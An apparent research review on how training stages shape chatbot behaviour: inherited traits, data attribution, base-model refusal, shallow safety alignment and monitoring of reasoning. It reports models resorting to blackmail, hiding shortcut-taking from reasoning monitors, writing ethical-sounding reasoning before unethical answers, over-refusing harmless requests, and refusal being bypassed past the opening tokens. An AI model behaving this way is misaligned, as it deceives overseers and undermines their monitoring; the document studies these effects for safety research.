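Models often write the answers that developers use for SFT, and those models have often been through preference training. A trait that first appears at SFT may therefore come from an older model's preference training. In Bhatia and colleagues' SFT experiments, for example, the answers that shifted the models' political stances came from OpenAI models trained with human feedback.

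Suppose, using invented figures, that preference training raises an older model's rate of agreement with false claims from 20% to 50%. A new model learns from the older model's answers by SFT and agrees 45% of the time. Its own preference training raises this to 46%, so comparing the new model before and after that stage would correctly show an increase of 1 point. But if the developer had used answers that the older model wrote before its preference training, the new model might have agreed only 20% of the time after SFT. Preference training across both generations would then account for 26 points. The 1-point figure helps a developer decide whether to keep the current preference stage, but the 26-point figure is closer to what people mean when they ask whether RLHF made chatbots agreeable.

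Google DeepMind tested how traits pass from teacher to student in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), its follow-up to the Gemini comparison. The team studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and some other models lacked. Gemini used emotional language when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

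The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, along with the original answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and collected a new set of answers from each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model separately on each of the four sets. The student trained on Gemini's answers expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail, but neither trait persisted in the student trained on the original answers. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher or lower in line with their teachers. Because the base model and prompts were the same each time, the teachers' answers must have caused these differences. Emotional language, however, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, whichever teacher answered them.

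To find which examples were responsible, the team selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date and changed only the answers to those prompts.

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, because the team deleted the prompts | Gemini's | Yes |

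The same pattern held for blackmail, with the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. Replacing the teacher's answers on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed a trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A developer who relied on deletion would have concluded that those examples didn't cause the trait.

A likely reason is that deletion leaves the student with no example of how to answer such prompts, so it generalises from the teacher's other answers, whereas replacement gives it a different example to follow. The team could not tell whether the remaining answers contained milder versions of the trait or taught the student a general character that included the trait. They found evidence against another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated data because it started from the same weights as its teacher. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini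 3 Flash started from different weights.

The experiment doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired these traits. It could have learned them in preference training, other reinforcement learning or pretraining, or from a teacher of its own. The team notes that a behaviour becomes easier to pass on once a teacher has learned it, for example through reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one student on answers from a teacher saved before its preference training, and another on answers from the same teacher saved afterwards. Researchers could do this with Olmo 3's public checkpoints.

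Other work suggests that filters won't reliably stop such inheritance. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher was an agent with a preference for destructive actions. After a keyword filter had cleaned the 1,200 training records, a judge model found one more destructive command. Removing that record did not reduce the transfer. The average over three runs rose from 35.5% to 41.8% because one run went from 8.8% to 27.8%, a change better explained by randomness between runs than by the record's removal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a taught preference for owls through ten generations of models trained on one another's filtered output and finds that it decays slowly. A preference for owls is very different from sycophancy, but if preference effects last as long, comparing the stages of one model will miss most of their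 history.

### Tracing a change to individual examples

When the preference data is public, researchers can look for the pairs that changed the model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a safety failure in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After SFT, the model refused one class of harmful requests, defined by their form rather than their subject, but after DPO it often complied with them. The 32-billion-parameter version changed even more.

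Their method uses activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Write $h(x,y)$ for the SFT checkpoint's activations on a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, averaged over the tokens. The researchers found 150 prompts where the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. For these they computed the average difference between the two models' answers:

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[h(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\mathrm{SFT}})\big]$$

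This vector represents the change from refusing to complying. They also computed a vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, running from the rejected answer to the preferred one:

$$d = h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$$

DPO pushes the model roughly in the direction of $d$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the push from one pair matches the change in behaviour:

$$\cos(v,d) = \frac{v \cdot d}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}$$

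Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. As a check, the researchers added $v$ to the SFT model's activations while it wrote. The model began to comply with the affected class of requests, while its answers to other harmful requests hardly changed.

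Similarity alone doesn't prove that a pair caused the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. They tested each new model on 120 separate prompts from real conversations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
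| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

This is strong evidence that preference training caused the failure, because only the preference data changed while the base model and SFT stayed the same. Swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs, because a swapped pair trains the model to refuse. Replacing a teacher's answers similarly worked better than removing them for Gemini.

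The Allen Institute for AI's method of building the dataset helps explain how such pairs got in. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the rest. An answer that did what the user asked could therefore be marked as preferred over a refusal. In other pairs with similar requests, the refusal was marked as preferred, so the data were inconsistent. No human rater chose the harmful answers, so the result concerns preference training in the broad sense.

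The 84% figure needs some caution. Xiao and Aranguri used four ranking methods to pick source models, each method picked a different four, and 84% is the best result. Removing pairs and swapping their labels both slightly increased over-refusal, and swapping labels also slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test. When the researchers removed the fewest pairs, two rival ranking methods did better than theirs. But their method was much cheaper. Once they had $v$, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model.

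Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) aims to find such problems before training. The company trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on the preference data behind Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. DPO again made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The company's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned ($R^2 = 0.9$). Correcting the responsible data prevented the loss of safety while keeping the gains in general performance. However, the models still invented more web links than before DPO, and the company could not fully stop them from praising users for nonsensical claims about physics.

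Goodfire is building these techniques into a product, so independent support matters. Sun, Conmy and Engels provide some in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026). They found that safety-related values in Olmo 3's answers rose during SFT and fell during DPO. From the preference data alone, they predicted which values would change most, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

### When the signal is spread over the whole dataset

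Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples works much less well when thousands of examples each encourage it slightly. Rosser and Lee (2026) trained a low-compute version of Olmo 3's SFT model on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that it showed more than the pre-SFT model did. These included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

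For most behaviours, removing the training examples that looked most responsible worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that looked most responsible did not make the model validate feelings any less. Removing every bold marker from the training answers did not reduce the share of responses that used bold. However, removing the top-ranked examples for refusal clearly reduced it.

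The ranking methods did work when the cause was concentrated in part of the data. As a control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave bad answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the 6,000 that a judge model ranked highest lowered it to zero.

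A hypothetical calculation shows why a good ranking can still fail. Suppose that SFT on 25,000 examples raises the log-odds of a behaviour from −3 to 2, and so its frequency from 5% to 88%. If 500 examples cause the whole change, removing the 10% of the data that contains them returns the frequency to 5%. If all 25,000 contribute equally, no ranking can beat a random choice. Removing any 10% then reverses only a tenth of the change in log-odds, which leaves the frequency at 82%, and removing any 25% leaves it at 68%.

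Rosser and Lee think another explanation is more likely for Olmo 3. The model may have learned a complete assistant character during midtraining, before SFT began, and almost any SFT data may be enough to bring it out. When they trained only on programming problems, most of the seven behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Their experiment used about 1% of the SFT data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full-scale training might give somewhat different results.

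These findings fit the contrast between refusals and sycophancy in the Olmo models. Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful compliance by removing 8% of the preference pairs, but Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs without reducing sycophancy. The training stage as a whole may have caused a behaviour even if no small set of examples is responsible for it. To test for that, researchers have to replace a large part of the data, such as all the answers from one teacher, while keeping the prompts the same.

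### What outsiders would need

For outsiders to repeat these comparisons on a commercial chatbot, its developer would have to publish a good deal more than a system card.

| Material | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, preference training and any later stage | Measure the change at each stage, including changes that later stages reverse |
| SFT prompts and answers, with the model and system prompt behind each answer | Replace a teacher's answers and check for inherited traits |
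| Preference pairs, with their labels, the judges' instructions and the source of each answer | Remove or swap suspect pairs and repeat the training |
| Training code and settings, with results from repeated runs | Distinguish an effect from chance |
| Test prompts, sampling settings, grading instructions and raw answers | Repeat the measurements |

The Allen Institute (Ai2) publishes most of this for its Olmo models, and argues that open systems let researchers isolate such relationships by experiment instead of guessing at them afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri could remove four source models' answers only because the dataset recorded which model wrote each one.

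Commercial developers are unlikely to release their weights and data, but they could let an outside evaluator test the SFT checkpoint, and they could publish the test prompts and exact scores with confidence intervals. The prompts alone would help. A reader of Google DeepMind's post on inherited traits asked for the 800 prompts about documents from 2026. In a quick test, the reader had found that Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. Without the original prompts, outsiders can't tell whether this result differs from Google DeepMind's because Gemma differs from Gemini or because the tests differ.

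The origin of the SFT answers is the item developers could most easily overlook, because it concerns older models and not the one they are releasing. If they publish every checkpoint but omit it, outsiders can measure what the latest round of preference training added, but not what earlier rounds passed on through those answers.

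## Separating post-training from pretraining

Google DeepMind attributed most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT combined, which leaves open how much came from pretraining alone. Comparing the base model with the finished model may not accurately measure the effect of post-training, because base models are hard to test fairly and their behaviour may already reflect the post-training of older chatbots.

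### Two traps in testing a base model

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the same model may look safe or unsafe depending on how the tester prompts it. The tester can give it a bare request, format the request as a chat, or write the opening of a harmful text and let the model continue.

Base models' scores can differ widely even on the same test. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrote standard harmful requests as openings for a model to continue. Its ordinary base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote harmful continuations for 44% of them. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same test on a base model of the same size and design and got 9.9%. The two models were pretrained on different text, and the scoring may have differed too. Comparisons between base models are therefore much more reliable within a study than between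 studies.

The second problem is that web text collected since the release of ChatGPT contains chatbot answers, including refusals. A base model trained on this text may refuse requests because it is imitating an older chatbot that learned to refuse in post-training. A researcher who compares the model before and after its own post-training would then attribute the refusal to pretraining, even if it originally came from another company's preference training.

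How much this matters is unknown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered their pretraining data for material about AI and flagged 9.3% of it. But the filter targeted any discussion of AI, as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so the figure is weak evidence of how many chatbot answers the data contained.

### How often base models refuse

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.2%, and Mistral-7B refused 15.6%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 48.4%, Qwen with 32.7%, and Mistral with 42.1%.

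Suppose that developers turned all three models into chatbots that refused every BeaverTails question. In a before-and-after comparison, post-training would appear to have contributed 52 percentage points for Llama and 84 for Mistral, although the finished chatbots would behave identically on these questions.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of each base model that produce refusals. They froze the weights and learned an on-off switch for each neuron, so that the model would refuse with only the selected neurons on and comply with only the rest on. With fewer than 1% of their neurons on, the models refused every harmful BeaverTails question. Without those neurons, they refused none, and compliance on HarmBench rose to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

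Yu and colleagues conclude that a weak refusal mechanism exists before any safety training. The refusal rates support this better than the neuron search does. The researchers chose the switches by training them on refusals and harmful answers, so the search may have partly created the behaviour it found. Separate searches of the same checkpoint also selected neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average.

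### A direction that fine-tuning reuses

Simpler evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference $r$ between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, then removed that direction from every activation $x$ while the model wrote its answer:

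$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and the subtracted term is the part of $x$ that lies along it. With the direction removed, the models complied with many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". The method worked both on preference-trained models and on models that had only been fine-tuned, so this mechanism does not depend on preference training.

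In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues report that the refusal direction already exists in base models, and infer that fine-tuning repurposes it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites related work in which a refusal direction taken from a chat model also worked in its base model.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, pretraining teaches the model to recognise dangerous requests, and post-training teaches it to refuse them. This would help explain why the models Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals needed only a few training steps to refuse nearly all harmful requests.

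Arditi and colleagues also write that base models don't refuse harmful requests, which conflicts with the rates Yu and colleagues found. They prompted the base models without a chat format, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Adding stories about AI to pretraining

To show which pretraining text caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the text and keep the later training the same. Testing existing base models isn't enough. Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

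The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In a typical scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the scenarios based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
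|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of aligned AI. Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the ordinary model but slightly increased them in the model trained on the stories. Tice and colleagues think this is because the post-training data dealt with misuse and toxic language, whereas the stories dealt with deception and the pursuit of power.

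The difference between 34% and 9% is large enough to matter, but it comes from answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the aligned option might not act that way when it has tools and a task to finish, and the test doesn't measure refusals. The error bars also reflect only different wordings of the prompt, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the models.

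### What the model read last

In their final-window experiment, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro compared versions of a small OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last text they were trained on before SFT. The versions refused at similar rates after SFT, but DPO then lowered the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points less in the version that had finished on safety text than in the one that had finished on web text.

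DPO weakened refusal less when the model had trained on the safety text last. A further test compared two versions trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate by about 21 points in the version trained on the safety text last and by 36 points in the version trained on it first.

The models were probably not just memorising refusal phrases. Another version had finished on documents about how AI should behave. Those documents contained more refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

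The same contrast appeared when Lu and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena as the preference data, and again in Pythia, another model family. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the Pythia model that had finished on web text and by 10.5 points in the one that had finished on safety text. The two Pythia models already had different refusal rates after SFT, so the Pythia comparison is weaker evidence than the OLMo one.

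The retained refusals did not distinguish well between harmful and harmless prompts. The version that finished on safety text also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two versions' answers. Counting refusals alone would therefore overstate how much safer that version was.

### Safety-focused pretraining and over-refusal

Maini and colleagues tried to make all of pretraining safer. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones with explanations of the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into lessons about why the request was wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe text, so that the model trained on it could learn to predict when its own writing was becoming unsafe.

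This reduced harmful continuations by the base model from 44% to 11%. After the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, the ordinary and safety-pretrained models both complied with almost no harmful requests. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained on the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons complied with 20.0%. With the warning tags and a decoding method that avoided text likely to trigger them, the rate was about 8%. As in the final-window study, a test straight after instruction tuning would have missed an effect of pretraining.

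Removing harmful text without replacing it made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A model pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of these requests after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned how to respond to harmful material.

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction, but found none on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Li, Tang and colleagues later tested the released model, SafeLM, on 300 ordinary requests. It scored 88.7% for helpfulness, against 93.7% for their own baseline. SafeLM refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and to help with an advertisement for nappies. It also followed instructions much less accurately than the baseline. But the two models had different post-training data, and SafeLM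 had six times as much pretraining, so safety-focused pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied only the point in pretraining at which safety data was introduced. Introducing it earlier made models slightly more likely to answer harmless requests with ordinary decoding, but slightly more likely to refuse them with the decoding method that uses warning tags. The effect of earlier safety data on over-refusal therefore depends partly on how the developer runs the finished model.

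Li, Tang and colleagues tried a different approach that did not increase over-refusal. They split the pretraining text into short segments and added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. They compared models trained with such verdicts in pretraining only, in SFT only, in both and in neither. They tested each model by giving it the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to continue.

| Where the training text had safety verdicts | Harmful continuations |
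|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts to pretraining reduced harmful continuations by 10 points when combined with matching SFT, but made no useful difference without it. This differs from the earlier invented example, where the two stages mostly fixed the same answers. Testing the pretraining change without the matching SFT would have missed its benefit.

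### OpenAI's negative result

The experiments above used small models and little or no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the stories from Tice and colleagues on a larger reasoning model, similar to o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of stories about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither. All three then received SFT and verifiable-reward training on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the stories.

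As expected, the copy trained on aligned stories did best on the multiple-choice scenarios, and the copy trained on misaligned stories did worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three copies chose the aligned option much more often.

The ranking mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive answers, with identifying details removed. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned stories scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained without stories. In tests of agents, which included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

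OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. That would explain why stories about misbehaving AI did not make the model worse. Tice and colleagues had already found something similar. After post-training, their model trained on stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one.

### What may reconcile the findings

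The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found an effect on multiple-choice questions resembling the stories, but only OpenAI tested whether the effect extended to realistic conversations and agents. The kind of text may matter, because a story about an AI making the right choice teaches the model what such an AI would choose but gives it little practice in handling a harmful request or completing a task honestly.

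Scale is another possible explanation. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, 16 times as many as OpenAI did, and trained their model on far less other text. In the final-window study, 500 million tokens of safety text gave 9.1 points of protection when they equalled 1% of the earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 at 0.0125%. If OpenAI's model was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, the low end of Lambert's range for modern pretraining, the stories amounted to less than 0.007% of that total. But they did change its multiple-choice answers, so there were enough of them for the model to learn something.

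Later reinforcement learning may also have reduced the effect. Alignment improved during this training on all but one of OpenAI's chat tests, and on the realistic tests the amount of this training mattered more than which stories were in the model's training data. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used it on a simple arithmetic task, and the effect of the last pretraining text survived. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in their web-text version and by 6.1 in their safety-text version. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always erase the effects of pretraining, though a short run on arithmetic is a weak test of what a commercial developer's training would do.

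To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to start from one base model and independently vary the amount of added text, the type of text and the length of reinforcement learning. The tests would also have to include realistic tasks, because the multiple-choice results alone would make the effect look more general than it is.

### Effect sizes belong to pipelines

Both the final-window study and Zbib and colleagues' DPO experiments found that the same preference data can have different effects on different base models. A claim such as "DPO reduces refusals by 30 points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the base model, SFT dataset, preference dataset and settings used. To find out whether the figure applies to another model, a developer has to repeat the comparison on that model.

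Published models rarely let us separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, far more than some other released chat models. Yu and colleagues found a low refusal rate in a Mistral base model, but they used different tests on an earlier version, and the developer has not disclosed the post-training data. The chat model's compliance could come from its pretraining, from too few refusals in SFT, or from preference training that rewarded helpful answers.

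## Checking whether behaviour changed or only its appearance

Even when researchers know which stage of training improved a score, they may not know what improved. Preference training rewards what a judge can see in an answer, so it does little to correct faults that the judge misses or that appear only in response to requests the judge never reads.

Suppose a shop trains its support chatbot to stop promising refunds that the shop doesn't give. Reviewers read its answers about refunds and mark down any in which they notice a false promise. The share of answers they mark down falls from 20% to 2%. The chatbot may have stopped making false promises altogether. It may have stopped making them about refunds but still make them about delivery dates. Or it may now word them so vaguely that reviewers miss them while customers still rely on them.

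The reviewers' score is the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, the shop needs a check that was not used in training, such as comparing each answer with its written policy.

| What the training produced | Refund answers, scored by reviewers | Refund answers, checked against the policy | Answers on new subjects, checked against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better disposition | Good | Good | Good |
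| Good behaviour only in familiar cases | Good | Good | Poor |
| A fault that no longer shows | Good | Poor | Usually poor |

A real model can combine these. Wen and colleagues made the comparison in the middle columns when they checked answers that had misled human judges. They found that approval had risen while accuracy had barely changed.

### Safety training that acts on the opening words

The best-known evidence that good behaviour can be narrow concerns where it occurs within an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

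The Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with a short refusal and let the model continue, those shares fell to 2–16% for Llama and 1–14% for Gemma, depending on the refusal's wording. Base models learn in pretraining that text starting as a refusal usually continues as one. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making the first few words of a refusal more likely.

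To find out whether developers' training had done this, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the two versions' predictions at each token position $k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

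The formulas for preference training help explain why. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio $s(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum over positions:

$$s(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The loss depends only on the probability of each answer as a whole. If training lowers the probability of a compliant first word from 50% to 0.05%, every answer that begins with that word becomes 1,000 times less likely, even if the model's predictions for the rest of the answer stay the same.

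Qi and colleagues give a related reason for each kind of training. In SFT, people write responses that refuse from the start, because it would be unnatural to begin a harmful answer and then decline. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chatbot writes. Once the chatbot reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward model could penalise.

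Safety training protects weakly whenever something gets the model past the opening words of its answer. In Qi and colleagues' tests of this, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half. They also found that later fine-tuning changes the opening words most, which may be why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training.

These are 2024 results for small models, and developers can train safety more deeply. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start with unsafe text and then return to a refusal, and the resulting models were often more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training lowered the probability of unsafe text throughout the answer. The effect was about three times that of standard DPO when summed over all positions, and 2.7 times between tokens 20 and 100. The shallowness therefore depends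 on how preference training is done.

Models also seem to retain some ability to recognise harm after the opening of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly that activity distinguished it from a harmless one, but the model lacked a strong tendency to stop.

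### How different methods compute a refusal

Two models with the same refusal rate may arrive at their refusals differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three training methods on three base models: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model. It tests the resulting models on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests worded to get round refusals, and on XSTest's harmless prompts. Each cell gives the unsafe response rate, then the over-refusal rate.

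| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

SFT lowered the unsafe response rate only modestly on these difficult requests, while preference training lowered it a great deal. This suggests that preference training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests even when they aren't plainly worded. But the preference-trained models also refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

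Nguyen and colleagues changed the data along with the training method, so their comparison of SFT and ORPO is not fully controlled. For SFT, they used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones, and for ORPO, they used 11,179 prompts matched to an existing safety dataset. The preference-trained Llama also got only 28.5% of the questions right in a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give about 25%, so some of its safe answers may have been safe because they were poor.

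Nguyen and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to measure the refusal direction inside the models. In all three families, the directions from SFT and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the one from reasoning-based training. The researchers also transferred internal activity between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after SFT. After preference training, the effect was spread across several feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect after every training method.

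Nguyen and colleagues think that heavy reliance on attention heads made the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma more vulnerable to misleading framing. This fits their results, but they did not test it by changing the components and measuring the vulnerability again. The component rankings for Gemma were also unstable under resampling, with rank correlations of 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after preference training.

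No method tested delivered all three desired properties: refusals that don't depend on a few components, safety that can be strengthened without loss of ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. For instance, pushing the SFT version of Llama strongly towards refusal cut its exam accuracy from 35.5% to zero. A buyer who sees equal refusal scores for two models shouldn't assume that they will respond equally well to unfamiliar requests or later adjustments.

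### The Gemini accident

An accident at Google is a clear example of a fault becoming harder to see. Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended.

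According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by hacking-related words in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. A tester who looked only at the first figure would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$.

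The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

This accident happened while Google was penalising shortcuts on tasks, not during preference training, in which a judge chooses the better of two answers. It still matters for judging preference training because both methods reward or penalise what a judge notices in a text, so a model can raise its score by removing either a fault or only the sign of it. Preference training on finished answers may also affect reasoning that the judge never reads. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a penalty for mentioning cheating in the answer also removed the mention from the reasoning.

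An earlier paper, *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models*, examined whether fine-tuning reduces bad behaviour or conceals it. In role-play exercises, some fine-tuned models stopped writing their reasoning, or wrote ethical-sounding reasoning before an unethical answer. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum posts, Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model. If its reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, that is therefore weaker evidence that it took none than it would be for other models.

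A detector can lose its value as a test once developers train a model against it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors had missed. Google responds to the problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence.

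### Models that follow the grader

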